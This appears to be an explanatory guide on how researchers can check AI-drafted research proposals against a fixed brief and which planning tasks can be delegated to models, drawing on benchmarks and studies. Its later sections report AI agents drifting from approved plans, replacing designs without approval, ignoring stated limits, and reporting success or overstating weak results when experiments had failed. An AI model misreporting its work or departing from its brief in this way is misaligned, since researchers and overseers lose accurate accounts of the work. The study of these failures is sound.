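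The low kappa between the checkers and the judge doesn't show which was wrong. A checker may have found one acceptable number and missed a conflicting one elsewhere, or the judge may have called a constraint stretched when the number was within the limit. When Kruthof counted only clear violations, kappa rose to 0.37. It was highest for budgets, at 0.61, and zero for numerical ranges and physical quantities. The checkers agreed no better with the human readers (kappa 0.16 on 172 cases). Kruthof had hoped to use the checkers to calibrate the judge but concluded that they can't.

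Programs are still useful for narrower tasks. If the researcher enters the sample size and the cost of each item in a table, a program can add up the costs and compare the sample size and total cost with the brief. This avoids extracting numbers from prose, which is unreliable, but somebody still has to confirm that the table matches the proposal.

### How well do human readers agree?

All of these comparisons treat the human labels as correct, but the readers often disagreed with one another. Even on the constraints that a program could test, kappa between pairs of readers ranged from 0.22 to 0.73 and averaged 0.46. Across all constraints, the paper first reported a range of 0.38 to 0.87. The judge's kappa with the readers' middle score was 0.39, near the bottom of that range.

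This limits how well any judge can do in the comparison. If two careful people apply the same constraint differently, no judge can agree with both. Another group of readers might have agreed with the judge on some of the violations it "missed".

Disagreement among the readers probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even the most lenient reader found 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals, while the constraint-by-constraint judge found none in the 78 proposals that both it and the readers checked. The sets don't match exactly, and the readers' set included proposals from the two models that the judge's set left out, one of which, Llama, had many violations. But the judge still seems to have been more lenient than any of the readers.

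The readers also worked fairly quickly. According to their instructions, the 55 proposals would take about two hours, or just over two minutes each, and required no expertise in the field. The readers could easily have overlooked a conflict between two distant sections or misunderstood a technical term. *SoundnessBench* can't provide a better human standard, because only one expert assessed each proposal, and Ho and colleagues say their labels don't establish how well people can do the task.

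The volunteer readers disagreed even though Kruthof had aimed for yes-or-no constraints. The researcher who wrote a brief is better placed to judge than these readers, because the researcher knows what each constraint is meant to rule out. If the researcher can't decide whether a proposal meets a constraint, the brief may need rewording before another person or a model can give a useful answer.

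## How can a researcher combine restatement with checking the proposal?

A researcher can keep the brief in a file, ask the model to restate it to check whether the model still has the requirements right, and check the proposal against the file one hard constraint at a time. Both checks are needed because a model can restate a brief correctly and still break it, or lose a requirement that the current draft happens to meet. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, but experiments on other tasks support some of the steps. The rest are inferences. Even with this procedure, a model's approval isn't safe to rely on. If the model checking the proposals were as lenient as DriftBench's judge, about a third of those it approved after pressure to improve would still contain a violation.

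### The procedure

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the brief in a file outside the conversation, and make every change to it there. | Experiments on long sessions |
| 2. Number the hard constraints and banned moves, and word each so that a reader can check it against the text. | Inference, with some support from an experiment |
| 3. After any summary, and before the final draft, ask the model to restate the brief, and compare the answer with the file. | Inference |
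| 4. Open a new session containing only the brief and the proposal, without the model's own checklist. | One small experiment with mixed results; removing the checklist is an inference |
| 5. For each constraint, find the sentence or number in the proposal that bears on it and compare it with the brief, by program or by eye. If there is no such evidence, count the constraint as unmet. | Experiment on other tasks |
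| 6. List everything in the proposal that nobody requested, and compare the list with the banned moves. | Inference |
| 7. Have a person decide every stretched constraint and every change to the brief. | Inference |

The file protects the brief from compaction, which shortens a long session. Wang and colleagues tested constraints they had written themselves and 126 from real software requests. No compaction method they tested kept more than 28.6% of those 126.

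With a file, a program can also detect changes. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates machine-learning research ideas, each with a computing budget and a prediction that could prove the idea wrong. One step audits the idea but can't edit it, and another makes the repairs but isn't allowed to alter the budget or the prediction. A program compares the wording of the budget and prediction before and after the repairs and rejects any difference.

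This comparison would detect a cap that changed from $50,000 to $60,000, but not a design that costs $60,000 when the cap is still $50,000. It can show whether the commitments have changed, but not whether the plan meets them. Zhao and colleagues had automated judges rate the quality and novelty of the ideas, but didn't measure how often the safeguard prevented an error.

When numbering the constraints, the researcher can also split any that contain more than one requirement. The measles brief, for example, requires the analysis to control for population density and median household income. Listing these as items 5a and 5b makes it clear that a proposal controlling only for density fails 5b, whereas the same proposal could pass as "mostly met" against a single item. The researcher may also need to define a budget cap by stating whether it includes the university's overheads.

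The restatement in step 3 should be word for word, so that any difference from the file stands out. Some chat software lets the user branch a conversation, and asking for the restatement in a branch keeps a wrong answer out of the main session. If the software can't do this, the researcher can paste the original wording directly after a wrong answer.

### Does a new session help?

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The table shows the results. *Recall* is the share of planted errors the reviewer found, and *precision* is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

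| Type of review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, document only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| New session, document and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old one, but its small lead over a single review in the old session could easily be due to chance. Song excluded one of the three runs of that single review because its records may not have been raw model output. Including that run would have made the new session's lead statistically significant.

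The reviewer with the original request did somewhat worse than the one without it, although this difference could also be chance. Song's reviewers were looking for general faults such as wrong facts and contradictions, many of which a reader can find without the request. A compliance check still needs the brief, because a reader can't tell that a population floor of 1,000 is wrong without seeing that the brief says 10,000.

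The case for a new session is therefore modest, but starting one takes little effort and prevents the checker from seeing the model's earlier assurances. A more serious problem is that the reviewer in the new session missed nearly three-quarters of the planted errors, so a general request to "review this proposal" is unlikely to be enough.

### Requiring evidence for every verdict

A more demanding approach is to accept a verdict only if the checker can point to evidence for it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) tested such a system, called Sauron, on 100 tasks that an AI agent had done as a personal assistant, such as auditing a user's subscriptions. People had judged the agent's work against 2,586 criteria, about 26 per task, and found roughly 30% of them unmet.

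For each criterion, a model searches the saved files and the record of the agent's actions for evidence. It then makes a specific claim, such as that the stored savings goal is $20,000, and cites the location of the evidence. The software retrieves the content at that location. A program compares exact values, while a separate model call, given only the claim and the cited passage, assesses claims that need interpretation. Sauron rejects a claim if it can't retrieve the source, and marks a criterion as unmet if the search ends without a supported verdict.

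Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it marked as unmet were unmet according to the human labels. Its F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's final response. Sauron's full run cost about $298, or 12 cents per criterion, while the simpler judge cost $76.

Much of that advantage probably wouldn't carry over to research proposals, because the simpler judge couldn't see the files or the record of actions, whereas most of the evidence about a proposal is in its text. Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron with parts removed or replaced, using a set of 860 criteria, which gives a better idea of what each part contributes.

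| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the record of actions | −0.15 | 1.00 times |
| No checking of claims against their sources | −0.03 | 0.60 times |
| A separate session for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 times |
| The whole record in the context window, instead of selected excerpts | +0.01 | 3.03 times |

Checking claims against their sources, the part most relevant to a proposal, improved F1 only slightly and accounted for 40% of the cost. But the equivalent takes a researcher little effort. The checker can quote the passage behind each verdict, and the researcher can search the proposal for that passage to confirm that it exists and supports the verdict.

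Checking each criterion in a separate session cost more and brought no benefit, so a researcher can probably check a proposal against the whole brief in one new session, provided that every constraint gets its own verdict. For each constraint, the researcher could ask for the required value, the value found, the exact passage and a verdict of met, stretched, violated or no evidence. The request should also specify that a promise to comply does not count as evidence, just as Kruthof's programs did not count restated budget caps.

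Sauron disagreed with the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 34 of those cases, it marked a criterion as unmet because of its literal wording or a single clause, although the human labelers considered it satisfied overall. All but three of the 65 disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. This supports splitting compound constraints and having a person decide borderline cases.

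These results come from one agent doing one kind of work, and Sauron did less well on another test. Its F1 score was 0.53 when it had to identify 21 types of real error in the records of agents answering general questions. The two judges it was compared with scored lower, but a research proposal could still be harder for Sauron to check than a subscription audit.

### A similar workflow in software

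In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes a workflow in which one AI agent writes software and another evaluates it. Before each stage, the two agents agree on testable criteria, including 27 for one game-level editor. A stage fails if the work scores below the threshold for any criterion. The agents communicate through files.

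In one comparison, this workflow produced a game that worked, while a single agent's game did not respond to the player. The workflow also cost more than 20 times as much. It included a third agent that planned a much more ambitious program, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the evaluator contributed.

At first, the evaluator found real faults but then judged them unimportant. Similarly, the main judge in the measles session noticed the wrong population floor but called it ambiguous. Rajasekaran needed several rounds of reading the evaluator's records for verdicts that seemed wrong and adjusting its instructions. A researcher could adjust a checker the same way on a few old proposals before using it on a new one.

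### Checking one line of the measles brief

The table applies the procedure to the sixth hard constraint in the measles brief and the model's first draft.

| Part of the check | Result |
|---|---|
| Wording in the file | No counties with fewer than 10,000 residents |
| Restatement after turn 1 | 10,000, which matches the file |
| Evidence in the draft | The sample includes counties with at least 1,000 residents |
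| Comparison | 1,000 is lower than 10,000 |
| Verdict | Violated |
| Repair | Change the floor to 10,000 in the sampling plan and leave the rest alone |

The check would have caught the error before the user asked for any improvements. It would also work on the final proposal, even with the checklist removed. If the sampling plan still gave 1,000, the proposal would fail the constraint because the number was wrong. If the plan gave no floor, the proposal would fail for lack of evidence.

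Raising the floor to correct it removes counties from the sample, which could leave fewer than the 20 with a confirmed measles case that the brief also requires. The researcher therefore has to count the remaining counties with a confirmed case before accepting the correction. According to a prompt in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers against instructions, verifying each constraint in isolation loses context and leads to wrong verdicts. After the individual checks, it makes sense to look again, together, at constraints that share a sample, budget or timetable.

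In step 6, the researcher would find different problems. In this session, the main judge listed four additions that the brief didn't require: propensity-score weighting, 1,000 permutation trials, an event-study design, and an extra control based on influenza vaccination or library attendance. Only the influenza control came close to a banned move. The researcher might want to keep some of the others but should decide deliberately, because each one adds work.

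### Four combinations of results

Comparing the restatement with the proposal check helps to narrow down what went wrong.

| Restatement | Proposal | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Complies | No fault found | Decide any stretched constraints, then continue |
| Right | Doesn't comply | The model has the requirement but didn't apply it, carried an early error forward, or made an addition that conflicts with it | Point out the constraint and the faulty passage, and ask for that change only |
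| Wrong | Complies | The draft met the requirement before the model lost it, or the model made a slip in the restatement | Paste the original brief before any further revision, and leave the draft as it is |
| Wrong | Doesn't comply | The model lost or altered the requirement, and the error reached the draft | Paste the original brief or start a new session with it, then repair the draft |

The causes are inferences, and a single restatement can be misleading. In the measles session, the draft was wrong throughout while the restatements alternated between right and wrong, so the session would have moved between the second and fourth rows of the table.

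By far the most common failure in DriftBench was a correct restatement with a flawed proposal. But DriftBench always kept the brief in the context window, and wrong restatements are probably more common after compaction. A wrong restatement is worth correcting even when the draft complies, because the next revision may break the requirement.

Sometimes the model can't repair the draft because the requirements conflict, for example if too few counties satisfy both the population floor and the need for a measles case. The researcher then has to choose which requirement to change and record the change in the file before the model revises anything. After any repair, the researcher needs to check the whole proposal again, since a model can alter text it wasn't asked to change.

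### How much risk remains after a clean result?

The risk that a cleared proposal still contains a violation depends on how common violations are and how good the checker is. It is

remaining risk = P(1 − S) / [P(1 − S) + (1 − P)K]

where P is the share of proposals with a violation, S is the checker's sensitivity and K is its specificity.

In DriftBench, P was 36.6% for proposals written under pressure, and the judges' S was 16.7% and their K was 97.5%. The following results apply those rates to 1,000 proposals.

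| | Contains a violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 61 | 16 | 77 |
| Cleared | 305 | 618 | 923 |

Of the 923 proposals the judge cleared, 305 (33%) contain a violation, which is less than four percentage points below the rate for all proposals. The judge's flags are much more informative, since 61 of the 77 flagged proposals contain a violation.

Suppose instead that a checker had a sensitivity of 80% and the same specificity. It would catch 293 violating proposals and miss 73, so about 11% of the proposals it cleared would still violate a constraint. Removing the checklist and requiring evidence might raise sensitivity, but nobody has measured by how much on research proposals.

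The other inputs come from small samples. The 36.6% violation rate is based on 15 of 41 proposals, the judge's sensitivity on 5 of 30, and its specificity on 77 of 79. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 7% to 34%, which would put the remaining risk from 35% down to 28%. Uncertainty about the violation rate matters more. If the true rate were 24%, the remaining risk would be about 21%, and if it were 52%, about 48%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity also pool all four of DriftBench's conditions, so they may differ for proposals written under pressure.

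Checking constraints separately can also produce more false alarms per proposal. If a checker correctly clears 97% of the constraints that a proposal meets, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 17% of proposals that meet all six of their constraints. The researcher should therefore read the cited passage before asking for a repair.

Running the same judge again would probably miss the same violations, since Kruthof's judges rarely changed their scores on a second reading. A researcher who reads only the flagged items would also miss most violations, since the checker did not flag 305 of the 366 violating proposals in the example. It is safer to read the evidence for every constraint, including those the checker marked as met. With six constraints and a few banned moves, that means reading about ten short passages and adding up any costs spread across the proposal.

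## Which parts of research planning can be entrusted to a model?

Researchers can entrust a model with suggesting ideas, because they can easily discard the bad ones. A model can also choose the next experiment when a reliable score shows how well the last one worked. On tasks of that kind, the best model in an October 2026 test matched experts' results with less than half the computing time. Models are much less reliable at judging which ideas will succeed and at writing a complete plan. AI agents that had several days to answer an open research question produced papers that experts rejected. Most of this evidence comes from AI research, where experiments run on a computer, so it may not apply to fields such as epidemiology.

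### Generating many ideas

The best-known comparison of human and model ideas is now mainly of historical interest. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 language-technology researchers each wrote one idea, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the system had written them. The reviewers rated the system's ideas as significantly more novel and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm the difference in feasibility.

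The model's ideas needed heavy filtering. It produced 4,000 per topic, but only about 5% of them, or roughly 200, were distinct, even though its prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it to avoid repeats. A long list from a model may therefore contain far fewer distinct ideas than entries.

Ideas can differ from one another and still be of the same kind. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it, gave a model the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then classified the human and model ideas by motivation and by method, with seven categories for each.

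Across the nine models, between 47.1% and 64.2% of ideas were meant to bridge separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of the model ideas and 5.1% of the human ones. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty component or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had confused.

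Chen and colleagues measured the overall difference as

distance = ½ × the sum of |h − m| over the seven categories

where h is the share of human ideas in a category and m is the share of model ideas. A distance of 0.35 means that 35% of the model's ideas would have to move to another category to match the human distribution. For the reasons behind a study, the distance ranged from 0.348 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.521 for gpt-oss-120b.

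The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The prompt told them to look for gaps across the papers, which seems to invite ideas that connect the papers, although the same preference appeared with other prompts. The human ideas had also been through months of work and peer review, while each model had one attempt. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with. Researchers' first ideas might include more bridging than their published ones do.

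Reasoning before answering, an option for two of the models, raised the share of bridging ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither this nor summaries of the full papers brought the models closer to the human distribution. Asking a second model may add less variety than a researcher would hope, because ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash resembled each other more than they resembled the human idea from the same literature.

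Generating ideas is still one of the safer tasks for a researcher with a fixed brief to delegate. A narrow list does little harm if the researcher adds other kinds of idea, and rejecting an idea that needs a banned method takes only a few minutes. Asking directly for ideas that replace a component or test an assumption may help, but Chen and colleagues leave open how much such prompts would narrow the gap.

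### Judging which ideas are good

The model's ideas had an apparent advantage over human experts' ideas in the 2024 study, but it disappeared when people carried them out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from that study to 43 researchers, of whom 19 received a human expert's idea and 24 received one of the model's. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

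| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with only 43 projects this could be chance. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on most measures, but reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence. The firmer result is that the model's ideas fell significantly more in score than the human ideas on every measure.

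Reviewers of an unexecuted idea often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they also considered weak baselines, poor experimental design and high running costs. On most measures, scores before execution were only weakly related to scores after it. Experts therefore had trouble predicting success from a proposal, and we have little reason to expect a model to do it reliably from the same text.

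Feasibility is more relevant to a research brief. The human experts and the model were both told to propose projects achievable within three months. Even so, six of the model's 24 ideas included human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the 19 human ideas needed that change. In one case, a reviewer of the original idea had praised its plan to work with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation.

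The overall drop remained when Si and colleagues left out these six cases, so the cases don't explain it. But they suggest that a researcher should estimate the resources a model's idea would need before getting attached to it, particularly since resource limits were also the type of constraint models handled worst in DriftBench.

Models can judge quality from a text to some extent. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was shown pairs of conference submissions and picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when it chose the best 49 ideas from its own system's output, only 17 were among the 49 that the lead author chose. *SoundnessBench* showed that later models approved most flawed proposals under an ordinary prompt.

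A polished text can also mislead a judge. Li and Chen compared 26 pairs of ideas, each with a version its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it look up literature didn't prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have been better, but the judge had no evidence that they worked, whereas the authors' versions had come out of experiments.

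In research planning, a model's objections are more useful than its scores because they give a researcher something specific to check, which a novelty score of 8 out of 10 does not. The researcher can look up an earlier paper that the model flags as too similar, or run a small pilot of a step it flags as doubtful.

### Choosing experiments

Newer models do much better at a narrower task, choosing what to try next on a problem someone else has set. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The tested model described each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. This separated the tested model's choice of experiments from its programming skill.

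Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same model writing their code and no AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard. The main measure was

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

to reach the same score. If an expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

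Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, which corresponds to about 17 hours of computing for a result that took the expert 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead over the experts is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

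Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake noise for progress. In the strongest human attempts, researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. A researcher who uses the model can easily correct this weakness by requiring repeat runs in the plan.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 model submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature in any of them. None of the human submissions contained one either, so the result is not clear evidence of a limit on the models. The tasks may have rewarded good combinations of known methods.

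TasteVal provides little evidence about whether models respect a budget, because software ended each attempt when the time ran out. Other programs screened every proposed experiment and every report. An auditing model flagged no rule-breaking in the leading models' final submissions, but this doesn't show that they would keep to a brief without these controls. Researchers can make delegation safer with similar controls, such as a computing account with a spending limit that holds even if the model ignores it.

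The benchmark also leaves out the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn consider a significant part of research judgment. A good result in TasteVal therefore supports letting a model choose the order of experiments within a study, but not letting it decide whether the study is worth doing.

### Writing a full plan

A full plan requires all of these judgments at once, and each one has to fit the brief. DriftBench remains the most direct evidence on this. Its human readers found a violated constraint in more than a third of the proposals they checked from sessions where the model was pressed for improvements.

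Plans can also contain faults that no constraint in the brief mentions. For *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate ideas, hypotheses and experimental plans in machine learning. One project had to fit within six hours on a single graphics processor. The system recommended an approach as feasible within those limits, but it required far too much computation, and the system didn't address an expert's concerns about this. Another plan assumed that the model under study could learn from a fixed set of recorded data, but the method required it to keep collecting new data as it learned.

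Each plan stated a time limit or named a dataset, which any reader could have checked, but recognising the fault required knowing how the method works. Checking a proposal against the brief is therefore necessary but doesn't establish that the plan is sound, so someone who knows the field still has to read it.

More recent models still fall short on professional planning work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). That average also covers other work, such as graphic design, so it can't serve as a score for planning. In a November round with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra,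 none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Carrying the plan out

If an agent also carries out the plan, it can break the brief after the researcher has approved the text. Trehan and Chopra attempted four machine-learning papers this way, with Claude models writing and running the code. Three attempts failed. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. People still helped select the ideas, stopped most of the failing experiments and edited the paper.

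All three failed projects drifted from their plans. In one, the agent was supposed to combine a model that simulates an environment with a particular search method. Training ran into time limits after completing only 1% of its steps. The agent treated this as an error and replaced the design with a simpler standard method. The new program might well have run, but it would no longer have tested the original idea.

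The agents also tended to report success when an experiment had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra traced part of this to the evaluation step, where the model read summaries from the coding agent instead of the raw results. In one case, work continued even though the baseline (the existing method used for comparison) performed 95% below its published level, which would have made any improvement over it meaningless.

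Four attempts with models from 2025 can't establish a failure rate, but similar problems appeared in a better-funded test in 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits to work on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

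The agents completed all the engineering without human help, and their initial directions closely resembled those of the human authors. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. The human authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so the exact scores are less reliable than the specific faults they identified.

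Several of those faults concern stated limits. The agents ignored instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be, and neither paper met the conference's technical requirements. The agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent despite encouragement to use it, so staying under the spending cap did not show that they had planned their resources well.

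AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human authors, and over dozens of rounds the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and keeping the same approach. As with DriftBench's constraints, the model had the right information but didn't always act on it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and nearly all the same problems appeared.

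Newer models may do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and becoming harder to measure. Results from Claude Opus 4.8 cannot establish how Claude Fable 5.2 would handle the same question, and two projects are too few to tell whether the remaining problems will soon disappear.

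### Does an external test make the difference?

Models seem to do best when an external test can show whether the work succeeded. TasteVal had a score for every experiment, and in DELEGATE-52, Python code was the only kind of document that most models could edit repeatedly without serious damage. Programs also checked puzzle answers far better than GPT-4 did. If external tests are the reason models do better on some tasks, a researcher could delegate more by creating tests for parts of a plan.

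Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to testing this directly. On four of their tasks, they told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and withheld the data and scores that normally guide the work. The multiplier roughly halved, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the score available, so the experiment can't show whether people would have coped better without it.

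DriftBench includes a small coding pilot that might seem to show whether models can be trusted to keep to constraints. Kruthof gave three models ten programming briefs, either with a single request or with the usual four requests for improvement. Each model tried every brief twice under each condition. The table shows how many of each model's 20 results per condition scored below 4 on adherence, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6, and the corresponding rate for research proposals.

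| Model | Code, single request | Code, under pressure | Research proposals, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 15.8% |

The rates under pressure are similar for code and research proposals, but they don't have the same explanation. Flash-Lite already fell short in nearly every coding task before the user asked for improvements, so pressure can't have caused its high rate. For the other two models, the numbers are too small to separate the effect of pressure from faults that would have occurred without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's single-request figure is also misleading, because a length limit cut off seven of its eight low-scoring answers. No result in the pilot scored below 3, so by this judge's standard the models stretched requirements without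 clearly violating any.

The pilot doesn't resolve the question about external tests because the models in these 120 sessions never received any test results. The 16 programs that passed all their tests came from separate sessions, and Kruthof ran those tests only after the models had finished, so the models couldn't use the results to correct their work. The pilot compares two kinds of writing task, one of which could have had tests.

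A measurable goal isn't enough either. Epoch AI asked agents to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The best result reached 15% of the human method's gain, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agents' write-ups still overstated their results.

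An external test therefore probably helps a model improve a design and helps the researcher catch false claims, but it doesn't supply a missing idea. It also covers only what it measures, so a study could pass a spreadsheet check of its budget and sample size and still address the wrong question.

### Who answers for compliance?

The US National Science Foundation holds investigators responsible for the accuracy of AI-assisted proposals. Investigators who delegate a task to a model are therefore still responsible for the result, and they can't excuse an error by pointing to the model's checklist.

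A proposal that is accurate and meets its stated constraints could still break a funder's rules on using AI to prepare it. The researcher should read the current call for proposals before drafting and add any AI limits or disclosure requirements to the brief. It also makes sense to record which parts a model drafted, since that is hard to reconstruct after many revisions. Si and colleagues set similar terms in their 2025 study. Researchers who carried out an idea and published the work had to disclose whether the idea came from a person or an AI, and were responsible for the work's correctness.

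### The check each task needs

The table rates the evidence behind each recommendation, so a rating of "fairly strong" can apply to evidence that models do a task badly. The checks are mostly inferences from the faults described above.

| Task | Strength of evidence | What to delegate | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Fairly strong: two large comparisons with human ideas, though one used a 2024 model | A long list of candidates | Remove near-duplicates, add other kinds of idea, and compare each candidate with the brief |
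| Judging novelty and likely success | Fairly strong that a proposal's text is a poor guide | Objections and possible overlaps with earlier work | Search the literature and run a small pilot |
| Judging feasibility | Moderate: consistent faults, mostly in older models | A first estimate of costs and time | Have someone who knows the method check every item |
| Choosing experiments with a clear score | Moderate: one benchmark with eight AI research tasks | The choice and order of experiments | Enforce spending limits with software and repeat important runs |
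| Choosing experiments without a clear score | Weak: four tasks and two models | Suggestions | Have the researcher define success and approve each experiment |
| Writing a full plan | Fairly strong that plans can break their briefs, but from models since replaced | A draft | Check each hard constraint and banned move, then have an expert read the whole plan |
| Programming and running experiments | Moderate: agents completed the engineering in two demanding projects | The code and routine runs | Run tests, inspect the raw results, and compare the program with the approved plan |
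| Conducting an open-ended project | Weak but mostly negative: a handful of attempts | Individual steps under supervision | Have an expert review the direction early and the evidence behind every conclusion |
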